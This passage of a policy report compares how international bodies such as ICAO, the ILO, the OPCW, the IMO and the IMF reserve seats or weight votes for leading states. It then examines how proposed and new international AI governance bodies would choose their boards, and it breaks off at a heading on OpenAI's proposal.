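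The latest enlargement needed 128 ratifications. It had 103 by November 2024, according to ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Member States* (2024), so the Assembly still elected 36 members in 2025. CAPA's *ICAO to elect four additional Council member states in Nov-2026* (2026) noted that Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify. The amendment entered into force on 12 June 2026.

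It helped that the number of ratifications required stayed at 128 even as ICAO's membership grew after 2016, so each ratification brought the amendment closer to taking effect. At the IAEA, where the 1999 amendment still lacks enough ratifications, the number required rises as new members join. ICAO's amendment was also simpler. It changed one number in Article 50(a) and kept the three groups, so governments could support a larger Council without first agreeing on who should sit on it.

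The Council recommended filling all four new seats in Part Three, in a single ballot, and the Assembly held the election in a special session on 20 November 2026. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). A total of 158 states voted, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Türkiye, Uluslararası Sivil Havacılık Örgütü Konsey üyeliğine seçildi* (2026), so each candidate needed 80 votes.

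Türkiye and Ethiopia both have large international airlines, and Türkiye's transport minister presented the result as recognition of the country's strength in aviation. But officially, all four states are on the Council to represent their regions. The Council's recommendation applied only to this election. In 2028 the Assembly will have to divide all 40 seats among the three parts for the first time, and decide whether Part One should have ten, eleven or more seats.

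## Other formulas that give weight to leading states

The IAEA's Board picks the leading states itself, while at ICAO all members vote on them. Neither treaty specifies what to measure. Other organizations have tried statistical formulas, shares for each region, and votes in proportion to money.

### Industrial importance at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets international labour standards, and governments, employers and workers all sit on its Governing Body. When negotiators designed the ILO in 1919, Britain wanted permanent seats for the five main victors of the First World War. Belgium's representative objected that winning a war did not qualify a state to regulate labour. The negotiators instead reserved eight of the twelve government seats for the members "of the chief industrial importance". Article 393 of the Treaty of Versailles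 (Office of the Historian, *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*) gave the Council of the League of Nations the power to settle disputes over which states qualified.

A committee in London turned the phrase into a formula, which the historian Thomas Gidney reconstructs from the archives in *The Development Dichotomy*. Four of its seven measures were absolute: industrial population, horsepower used in industry, length of railways and size of the merchant fleet. The other three were relative: industrial workers as a share of the population, horsepower per head, and railway length per square kilometre. The leading state on each measure received 100 points and the others received points in proportion. The committee then doubled the points for industrial population, horsepower and merchant fleet.

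The committee had to name the first eight states before the ILO's first conference opened in Washington in October 1919, and it lacked the data to apply the formula. Its British member admitted that it had instead picked states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". They were Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. When the United States stayed out of the organization, the Governing Body gave the American seat to Denmark, partly because it wanted a northern European country.

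India complained within days of the selection. It was a British colony with its own ILO membership, and a British cabinet minister appointed its delegation, so a seat for India would also have given the British Empire a second voice. But India had a good case on the numbers. The table uses the scores the ILO later calculated, which leave out the United States.

| State | Three doubled measures | Railway length | Three relative measures | Official total | Total with no doubling |
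|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 146.4 | 92.3 | 13.8 | 252.5 (8th) | 179.3 (9th) |
| Switzerland | 29.2 | 7.9 | 176.4 | 213.5 (9th) | 198.9 (7th) |
| Norway | 51.2 | 5.0 | 150.9 | 207.1 (10th) | 181.5 (8th) |

India was therefore entitled to the eighth seat under the official formula only because of the doubling. If all seven measures had counted once, Switzerland and Norway would have been in the top eight, and India and Japan would not. India also fell to eleventh, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands, when the experts added each state's ranks on the seven measures instead of its points.

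States also disagreed about what the formula should count. India claimed 20 million industrial workers, but the ILO left out artisans and most farm workers and counted 8 million. India later put the figure at 12 million, plus 25.8 million in agriculture. On each measure, the leading state received 100 points and the others were scored in proportion. With India's combined total, India would have received 100 points for industrial population, and Britain, with 13 million workers, would have dropped from 100 to about 34. Poland, which had little coastline, wanted the merchant fleet removed from the formula. Switzerland argued that relative development and its own history in labour law should count for more.

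India's delegation ridiculed the relative measures by imagining a model state in the garden of the Palais des Nations in Geneva, with an industrial population that could sit on one chair. It said that the formula would rank this state fourth in the world. That is about right, since full marks on the three relative measures give 300 points, and Canada was fourth with 291.

The ILO brought in the Italian statistician Corrado Gini to write new criteria. He proposed eight, including the number of workers who migrated and the value of production and trade. The committee reviewing the question thought his criteria were better, but too many governments could not supply the figures they required, so it provisionally kept the old ones.

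The League Council settled the matter in September 1922 by giving seats to India and Canada and removing Denmark and Switzerland. The French member, Gabriel Hanotaux, conceded that the man in the street would call India a greater industrial state than Sweden. In its report, the Council acknowledged that it had also considered political factors. Britain supported India on the Council, and India had privately threatened to reduce its contribution to the League's budget.

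The statistics made India's claim hard to dismiss, because they showed that it ranked above two states already on the ILO's Governing Body. No excluded state has had comparable evidence at the IAEA. But the statistics could not settle who should get the last places, because that depended on the weights, the definitions and the method of adding up. An ILO commission saw this problem in 1922 and proposed reserving only six seats, because everyone agreed on the top six. The ILO's conference rejected the proposal by 62 votes to 8 after India and Canada objected.

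### The ILO's seats today

The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* now gives the ILO's Governing Body 28 government seats, ten of them for members of chief industrial importance. The holders are Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Belgium and Switzerland were among the original eight, and Canada was still on the list in 1948, when the Governing Body confirmed its seat, according to a document held by the National Library of New Zealand. So the list has changed more than it would have if it were purely honorary.

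Article 7 of the constitution now gives the decision to the Governing Body itself, but with two safeguards that the IAEA lacks. An impartial committee must first consider the question, and a state that disagrees with the result can appeal to the conference of all members. The ILO no longer uses the seven original measures. It changed its criteria several times in the 1930s and 1940s and, as Gidney notes, adopted nominal gross domestic product (GDP) in 1983. Nominal GDP favours large economies, as India had wanted in 1919, and almost every government publishes it. But it is a poor measure of industry, since a country can have a high GDP because of its banks or its oil.

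The Governing Body decided in spring 2026 to determine the ten again, and put the decision on its agenda for November. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) also records that the Governing Body asked for a proposal on appointing a committee of experts. Even with a single indicator, the last place could be hard to assign, because Brazil and Canada have had economies of nearly the same size in recent years and exchange rates could decide which one ranks higher.

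Many members would prefer to abolish the reserved seats. In 1986 the ILO's conference adopted an amendment that would abolish them and double the number of government seats to 56. Nearly all of the 56 would be divided among four regions, giving equal weight to each region's number of states, population and economic activity. Economic size would therefore still count, but by region rather than by state.

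The amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including at least five of the ten states whose privilege it would end. Any six of the ten can therefore block it by not ratifying it. An earlier version of this rule, in a 1946 text held by the National Library of New Zealand, required five of what were then eight states. The IAEA's designated members have no such protection, because an amendment to the IAEA Statute does not need acceptance by any particular state.

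Belgium, which no longer had a reserved seat, ratified the amendment in March 1988, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Instrument for the amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*. Of the ten states with reserved seats, only India and Italy had ratified it by 2024. The amendment was still not in force in 2026, forty years after its adoption. The ILO's *High-Level Event to promote the ratification of the 1986 Instrument of Amendment* announced a special event for that June, which the Governing Body had requested to promote the amendment. The ILO's experience suggests that whether a privilege lasts can depend more on whether the leading states must agree to give it up than on how a treaty defines those states.

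### Chemical industry seats, region by region

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites, so countries with large chemical industries have the most to open to inspection. Article VIII of the Convention reserves some of the 41 Executive Council seats for these countries, but divides those seats among the regions.

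| Region | Seats | Of these, for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

In each region, the industry seats go "as a rule" to the states with "the most significant national chemical industry", judged by internationally available data. The region's states choose who fills these seats, and the conference of all members then elects the Council for two years. The Convention does not specify whether the data should be sales, tonnage or the number of plants. The regional group must also take "other regional factors" into account.

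This design avoids a global ranking. Nobody has to decide whether Brazil's chemical industry is more important than Belgium's, because the two countries never compete for the same seat. It also guarantees places to African states that would not appear in any world top ten. But a state in a strong region can miss an industry seat even though its industry is much larger than that of a state holding one elsewhere. Together, the 16 states with industry seats could block any substantive decision, which requires 28 of the 41 votes.

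Eastern Europe has only one industry seat, and for many years Russia was the obvious holder. In November 2023, Russia failed to win election to the Council for the first time. It came last of four states competing for three seats, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It has lost every year since.

| Election | Eastern European states elected | Votes for Russia |
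|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65 |
| 2024 | Czechia, North Macedonia | 56 |
| 2025 | Slovakia, Slovenia, Ukraine | 51 |
| 2026 | Estonia, Poland | 46 |

The first three totals come from TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*, which also reports that Russia fell one vote short in 2023. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported the latest result, 117 votes for Poland and 111 for Estonia.

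Russia lost for political reasons. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributed the 2023 result to Russia's aggression against Ukraine and its violations of the Convention. Russia appealed to the treaty's own criterion in reply. According to TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council*, its ambassador said in 2024 that Russia had almost 37 per cent of the sites in Eastern Europe open to OPCW inspection, which made it "the undisputed leader in the region". The number of such sites is an imperfect measure of an industry's size, but Russia probably does have the region's largest chemical industry, and its opponents did not base their case on denying it.

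The wording did not protect Russia, for two reasons. First, "as a rule" allows exceptions. Second, the system depends on each regional group agreeing on its candidates, whom the conference can then approve. In 2025 the Eastern European group could not agree, according to *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, so all the members voted on five rival candidates. In such a vote, members can ignore the candidates' chemical industries.

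After the 2026 vote, Russia's ambassador complained that the result in effect changed the principles of the Convention and that a politically united bloc now held more than a third of the Council, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). He had a point about the industry seat, because the five Eastern European members from May 2026 to May 2027 (Czechia, North Macedonia, Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine) include neither Russia nor Poland, which is probably the region's second-largest chemical producer. But a state that the majority believes is using chemical weapons is a strange choice to supervise a ban on them. The Convention also tells members to have regard to "political and security interests", which gives them a better legal basis for excluding Russia than African states had against South Africa at the IAEA.

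### Several indicators in the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 follows the same regional approach but gives more guidance on what to count. Article II provides for an Executive Council of 51 members from six regions. In each region, at least a third of the seats must go to states chosen for their "nuclear capabilities relevant to the Treaty", as international data show them. The region may also consider three further indicators:

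- how many stations of the treaty's worldwide monitoring network a state hosts
- its expertise and experience in monitoring technology
- its contribution to the organization's budget

Each region decides which of these comes first. This is a good answer to the problem that the IAEA's expert group could not solve in 1997, because states that disagree about weights do not all have to use the same ones. Africa could give priority to monitoring stations and Western Europe to expertise. States within each region could still disagree, but the disagreement would involve fewer states and fewer seats.

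The indicators also include contributions to the treaty's work, so a state without a nuclear industry can improve its claim to a seat by hosting a seismic station. Denmark and Iran had tried to get contributions considered at the IAEA in 1956, but failed.

At least 20 of the 51 seats would be based on capability, because a third of each region's seats is rounded up to a whole number. One other seat per region would go to the state that had waited longest for a turn, with ties broken alphabetically. Regions would fill the remaining seats by rotation or election. The treaty also lists the states in each region. It places Israel in the Middle East and South Asia, and the question of Israel's region later stalled the IAEA's 1999 amendment.

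The CTBT can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including China, India and the United States, have not. The Executive Council therefore does not exist, and its formula for allocating seats has not been tested.

### Shipping and trade at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) regulates the safety of ships and pollution from them. Its assembly of all members elects a 40-seat Council every two years. Article 17 of the IMO's founding convention sets out three categories:

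- (a) ten states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services
- (b) ten other states with the largest interest in international seaborne trade
- (c) twenty other states with special interests in maritime transport or navigation, whose election ensures that all major geographic areas are represented

This resembles ICAO's three-part ballot, but the treaty itself fixes the number of seats in each category. It also puts countries that run many ships in category (a) and those that mostly send their goods on other countries' ships in category (b), whereas ICAO combines these two kinds of importance.

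Voters have a lot of freedom in judging which states have the "largest interest", because the convention does not specify how to measure it. Italy, Norway, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States hold seats in category (a), although none of them has one of the ten largest ship registers. Singapore, Malta and the Bahamas have top-ten registers but hold seats in category (c). One can defend this by counting the ships a country's companies own or manage, wherever they are registered.

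The IMO once had a stricter rule for its Maritime Safety Committee, which originally had 14 members. At least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the assembly did not elect Liberia or Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage. Critics of the two countries argued that most of the ships on their registers belonged to foreigners who had registered them there for convenience. The assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and in June 1960 the Court held by nine votes to five that the assembly had broken the convention. It reasoned that "largest" meant largest by registered tonnage, and that the assembly's power to elect members did not allow it to disregard the ranking.

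The assembly then reconstituted the committee with Liberia and Panama on it. This is the clearest case of a state enforcing a capability-based seat by law. It was possible because the treaty fixed both the number of places and a criterion that could be checked against published figures. South Africa could not do the same at the IAEA in 1977. The case also showed a weakness of simple indicators. Registered tonnage was easy to check, but countries with little control over the ships could rank high on it. The committee was later opened to all members, so the ranking no longer mattered.

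Russia lost its category (a) seat on the IMO Council in December 2023, when Liberia took a place in that category, and it failed to return in 2025. Russia's merchant fleet is not among the world's ten largest, so unlike its defeats at ICAO and the OPCW, this loss is easy to justify on technical grounds, even if the war was the main reason.

In 2021 the assembly adopted a plan to enlarge the Council to 52 seats, with 12 in each of the first two categories and 28 in the third. Two-thirds of the members must accept the change before it takes effect. The leading shipping and trading states would then have 24 of the 52 seats, or 46 per cent, compared with half today.

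### Votes in proportion to money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign debts. It gives leading states more votes instead of reserved seats. Each member has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its voting power. A formula that members agreed in 2008 gives an indication of what the quotas should be:

Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

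Each variable is the country's share of the world total. GDP is weighted 60 per cent at market exchange rates and 40 per cent adjusted for price differences between countries. Openness is a country's total payments to and from abroad, variability is how much its foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent of 0.95 slightly reduces the gap between large and small countries. The IMF then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent.

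Suppose a large country has 20 per cent of world GDP, 10 per cent of openness, 10 per cent of variability and 2 per cent of reserves. The sum in brackets is 10 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 14.6 per cent. For a small country with 0.2 per cent of GDP and 0.4 per cent of everything else, the sum is 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.3 per cent. The large country's sum is about 49 times the small country's, and the exponent reduces this ratio to about 40. Every member also receives the same number of basic votes, which narrows the gap a little more.

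The formula is precise, but it does not decide the quotas. Changing them requires 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can veto any change. China's actual share has remained at roughly half of what the formula would give it. A formula with published weights therefore did not stop incumbents from judging themselves, but it did make the gap visible and gave China an official figure to cite when it complains.

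Intelsat, the international organization that ran the first global network of communications satellites, tied votes to investment. Under the provisional arrangements of 1964, the American company Comsat had 61 per cent of the votes. Under a permanent agreement, in force from 1973, each participant invested in proportion to its use of the satellites and had votes on the Board of Governors in the same proportion. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares.

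Intelsat avoided most disputes over definitions because a participant's use of the system determined both its weight and how much it had to invest. Exaggerating its importance would therefore have cost a participant money. The American share fell substantially as other countries' use grew, without other members having to vote to reduce it. This worked for an organization that sold a service. An equivalent is harder to find for a regulator or an inspectorate, where the heaviest user of the system may be the state that most needs supervision. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

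### The designs compared

The last column of the table shows how easily a leading state can lose its seat or extra votes while it remains a member.

| Design | Who decides | What counts | Regional floor | Ease of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | The outgoing Board | Advancement in atomic energy, undefined | A seat for the leader of any area without a global leader | Hard; needs a Board majority for another state |
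| ICAO Council, Part One | All members, by secret ballot | Importance in air transport, undefined | None in Part One; Part Three covers the regions | Easy; voters leave the state off the ballot |
| ILO Governing Body | The Governing Body, after an impartial committee; appeal to the conference | Nominal GDP since 1983 | None for the ten reserved seats | Possible if another economy overtakes it; abolishing the seats needs five of the ten holders |
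| OPCW Executive Council | The regional group, then all members | Published data on the chemical industry, plus regional factors | Fixed industry seats in all five regions | Easy if the regional group cannot agree |
| CTBT Executive Council (not in force) | The regional group, then all members | Nuclear capabilities, monitoring stations, expertise and contributions | At least a third of each region's seats | Untested |
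| IMO Council, categories (a) and (b) | All members, by ballot | Interest in shipping or seaborne trade, no fixed indicator | None in (a) and (b); category (c) covers the regions | Easy; voters choose another state |
| IMF | Members, with 85% of the votes | GDP, openness, variability and reserves, as guidance | None; equal basic votes for every member | Very hard for the United States, which can veto changes to quotas |
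| Intelsat (1973–2001) | Automatic adjustment | Investment, based on use of the satellites | Small users in a region could share a governor | Votes fell as the participant's share of use fell |

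## What proposals for international AI bodies say about seats

Most proposals for an international AI body leave for later the question of who would sit on its board. Many cite the IAEA or ICAO, but usually for what the agency does, such as inspecting facilities or setting standards. A few do specify who gets seats, using different criteria: permanent membership of the UN Security Council, leverage over AI development, or AI capability.

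### Proposals that leave the seats open

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. One would build scientific consensus, one would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one would spread access to advanced AI, and one would do safety research. The paper compares the standard-setting body with the IAEA and ICAO but doesn't specify a board or voting rule for it.

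The proposals do discuss how many states should join. Broad membership helps when the aim is long-term consensus, but smaller groups of frontier AI states may have to deal with urgent risks first. A club of like-minded countries can decide more easily, though it may struggle to bring in the others. Ho and colleagues leave open which process would be both legitimate and effective. The IAEA and ICAO partly avoided this dilemma by combining near-universal membership with a smaller governing body.

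The paper also suggests ways to get states to take part. Members could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on participation, or restrict imports of AI from uncertified countries, much as states refuse flights from places without ICAO certification. These measures would mainly affect states that depend on other countries' AI, so the leading states would need a different reason to join.

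Robert Trager, a co-author of that paper, also led a separate 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) summarises it as a body that would monitor and certify whole jurisdictions, as ICAO does, rather than individual companies or data centres. The most sensitive vote in such a body would be on whether a country's regulation was good enough. If other countries refused to trade in AI with an uncertified country, the states casting that vote could seriously damage its industry.

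Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and large data centres directly, as the IAEA monitors nuclear facilities. It would grow out of the AI summits that governments have held since 2023 and a network of AI safety institutes set up by ten countries and the European Union. Belfield describes five phases of development, ending with trial inspections of data centres, but does not mention a board. Belfield also answers three criticisms of the IAEA comparison, none of them about who would run the agency: that states do not agree enough about the risks, that software is harder to control than nuclear material, and that the IAEA has failed.

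Belfield considers whether China should belong. An agency that included every state with frontier AI development would reduce the risk of one country undercutting the others on safety. But Belfield expects US–Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to American controls on chip exports, and fears of espionage to make this difficult, and thinks an agency of the United States and its allies, without China, is more likely. A capability-based seat would make little difference in that agency, because the United States would hold one under any definition and China, the other leading AI state, would not be a member.

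The missing board matters more because the plan also includes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that fell short of the agency's standards. Belfield acknowledges that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent this. Somebody would have to decide which countries complied, and at the IAEA the Board has that power. Countries at risk of losing their chip supply would want to know who would vote on compliance before they joined.

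### The IAEA Board as a precedent

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five arrangements: the IAEA, the OPCW, the START treaties between the United States and Russia, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports. One lesson they draw is that such bodies often give extra power to technologically advanced states while also reserving board seats for regions.

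One proposal suggests that a broad agreement could combine global representation with "permanent seats or extra decision-making power" for the leading nations. It also mentions a narrower agreement between the United States and China, modelled on the START treaties. Those treaties had a joint commission in which the two sides decided by consensus.

Permanent seats and extra power would go further than the IAEA Statute, whose negotiators rejected both. Wasil and colleagues describe the 13 designated seats as "guaranteed" to nations with advanced atomic technology, but they omit that the Board decides on these seats each year and that some go to area leaders. They also treat the OPCW's industry seats as fixed, although they mention that Russia lost its place there. Their account could easily give the impression that the IAEA has a settled way to identify the leading states. The paper does not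 propose a measure of leadership in AI, and it lists governance structures among the topics for future work.

### Seats for named powers

A draft treaty published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an International Superintelligence Agency to verify limits on AI development. The book argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. Article III of the treaty gives the agency a plenary and a 15-member Executive Council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold five seats. The plenary elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with regard for fair geographic representation.

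Each member has one vote, and there is no veto. If all 15 vote, most decisions need eight votes, including approval of a challenge inspection (an inspection of a site where another state suspects a violation). Appointing or dismissing the Director-General needs ten. The ten elected members could therefore make any decision even if all five permanent members objected. They would also form a quorum, so the five could not stop the Council from working by staying away.

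The Director-General could change the limits on computing power for AI training immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The United States and China would therefore be accepting limits on their own AI companies from a body that could outvote them both. Their position would be much weaker than on the Security Council, and either government may be hard to persuade to accept it.

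The treaty calls the five reserved seats "designated", but nobody would designate their holders each year, as the IAEA Board does for its own designated seats. This avoids having to define a leading state, but ties the seats to a political status that dates from 1945 and has nothing to do with AI. The treaty's enforcement system relies on tracking AI chips and overseeing their manufacture. Belfield lists five places where the key companies in the chip supply chain are concentrated: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Only the United States would have a guaranteed seat. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to win elections, and Taiwan might not be able to join at all, because most governments do not recognize it as a state.

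A state with a guaranteed seat also could not be voted out the way Russia was from the ICAO Council. That might reassure the five powers, but the other members could not remove a state that broke the treaty's limits on AI.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose another draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, governed by an Executive Council with those two countries as its only initial members. The coalition would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, and would have to approve and monitor any that used more than 10²².

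Scher and colleagues give two reasons for such a small council. Most frontier AI development takes place in these two countries, so no agreement could work without them. The coalition can also adapt its rules faster when fewer governments have to consent. Other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" might join the Council later.

"Specific leverage" is fairly close to a test for a capability-based seat, and it could cover a country that makes essential chip equipment but trains no advanced models. "Significant power" is much looser and could apply to almost any large country. The phrase also describes who might be admitted and does not entitle anyone to a seat. The United States and China would presumably decide whom to admit, much as the IAEA Board chooses its own designated members, but with two governments deciding instead of 35.

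On a council of two, neither member can outvote the other, so each has a veto in practice. This is probably the most attractive arrangement for the two leading AI states. It is less attractive for everyone else, since the proposal is for nearly all countries to join and accept limits that two governments would control.

### Votes in proportion to AI capability

Of the proposals, *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) ties power most directly to AI. Christoph prepared the report for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans across many kinds of intellectual task. The IAIGO would ban unauthorized AGI development, coordinate an international research programme and distribute the benefits.

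Its plenary would divide states into three tiers. States with "advanced AI capabilities" would be in Tier 1, with 100 base votes each and more for their technological contributions. Tier 2 states would each have 50 base votes and more based on population, and Tier 3 states would each have 25. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of all weighted votes.

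The base votes favour the leading states less than they seem to. The table applies them to a hypothetical membership of 185 states and leaves out the additional votes.

| Group | Members (invented) | Base votes each | Total votes | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 8% |
| Tier 2 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 32% |
| Tier 3 | 140 | 25 | 3,500 | 56% |
| Companies and civil society | – | – | 200 | 3% |
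| Total | | | 6,200 | |

The five leading states would need more than a third of the votes to block a critical decision together, so each would have to receive more than 470 additional votes, even if no other state received any. Their influence depends almost entirely on these additional votes, but the description of the voting system does not give a scale for them or explain how to measure "advanced AI capabilities". Christoph sets numerical thresholds for the computers and training runs that the organization would monitor, but not for Tier 1. A state just below Tier 1 would have half the base votes of a state just inside it, and would have good reason to dispute its classification.

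Christoph adds that no member or coalition could have more than 40 per cent of the total voting power, to prevent one bloc from dominating. Taken literally, the rule would prevent the plenary from deciding anything, because the states that vote for a proposal are a coalition and need more than half the votes to pass it. The rule could work only if it defined a coalition, for example as a formal alliance, and governments could get around the definition by cooperating informally.

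The Executive Council would include representatives of leading AI nations, private sector leaders and rotating members from other regions. The leading AI nations would have capability-based seats in the full sense, although Christoph does not say how many. Members would serve three-year terms and could serve only two in a row. If that limit applied to states as well as to individual representatives, the United States and China would both have to leave the Council after six years, which would defeat the purpose of giving them seats.

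The Council's voting rule is unclear too. One passage describes qualified majorities without vetoes, and another refers to a "usual consensus requirement" that the Council would relax in an emergency. The leading states would need to know which rule applied, because consensus would give every member a veto.

Seats for company leaders would depart further from the IAEA Board and the ICAO Council, where only states have seats. The ILO is a partial precedent, since employers and workers sit on its Governing Body. But ICAO's founders kept representatives with airline interests off the Interim Council. Christoph would instead give the regulated companies a direct part in decisions, arguing that they are unlikely to cooperate with a system that ignores their interests.

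The proposal would also have member states pay 70 per cent of the core budget, under a formula based on GDP and AI development capacity. A state that claimed a higher capability could gain votes but would also pay more, a little like the participants in Intelsat. This would discourage some exaggeration, but would not deter a rich government that valued the votes more than the money.

The table sets the proposals side by side.

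| Proposal | Who gets a place on the board | Test for a reserved place | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Not specified | None | Not specified |
| Belfield | Not specified; members probably US allies | None | Not specified |
| Wasil and colleagues | Possibly permanent seats for leading nations | Leadership in AI | Possibly extra power for leading nations |
| If Anyone Builds It | Five permanent members of the Security Council, ten elected states | Security Council status | One vote each, no veto |
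| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, perhaps others later | Power or leverage over AI development | With two members, neither can outvote the other |
| Christoph | Leading AI nations, company leaders, rotating states | AI capability | Weighted in the plenary; unclear on the Council |

### The United Nations: seats for experts

Governments have meanwhile set up AI bodies without reserving seats for the leading AI states. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 set out how they would work. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, a limit already in the July 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025).

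The panel has 40 members, who serve as individual experts rather than government representatives. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Whereas capability-based seats favour technologically leading states, this rule limits the United States and China to two members each, or 5 per cent of the panel, however many leading AI researchers they have.

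The Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments and other participants discuss AI policy. Every UN member can take part, and there are no board seats to compete for.

The General Assembly overwhelmingly approved the panel in February 2026, but the United States strongly objected (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The objection fits what the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected centralized international control of AI. The panel only assesses evidence and cannot bind anyone. If the US government objects even to that, its main concern is probably the existence of international authority over AI, and a reserved seat might not change its mind.

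### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further and founded a new organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Five more (Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States has not signed.

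WAICO's functions include harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a communications organization of post-Soviet states. Harmonizing standards resembles ICAO's work, but nothing suggests that WAICO's standards would bind members as ICAO's annexes can.

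The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has clearer rules for joining than for governing. Shortly before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared WAICO with fourteen other AI governance bodies and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). China presented the organization as open to any sovereign state, with no test of political values. The paper scored formal structure by giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and WAICO received one of the five points.

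In the same comparison, Guey and colleagues found a capability test in only one of the fifteen AI governance cases, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. That test concerned who could join, not who would sit on a board. Of the other fourteen cases, four were open to all states, four screened members by shared values, three were regional and three were clubs.

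The signing of the agreement gave WAICO a charter and its first members. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), an announcement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. The announcement does not mention a board or a voting rule. Its phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" could fit either equal votes or a large role for the host country. China might not need a reserved seat to lead WAICO, since it proposed the organization, hosts it and is by far its strongest member in AI.

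China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, publicly invited all parties to join WAICO in June 2026, according to Zhao's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, a common name for developing countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). After its long struggle to join an IAEA area group, Kazakhstan probably welcomed the chance to be a founding member of WAICO.

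UN Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke at the launch, saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Xinhua reported that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had announced in 2023. Every nation can have a seat in a plenary, but a smaller board has to leave most members off. Even with its newly enlarged Council, ICAO has 153 members without a seat.

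### OpenAI's proposal for a US-led body

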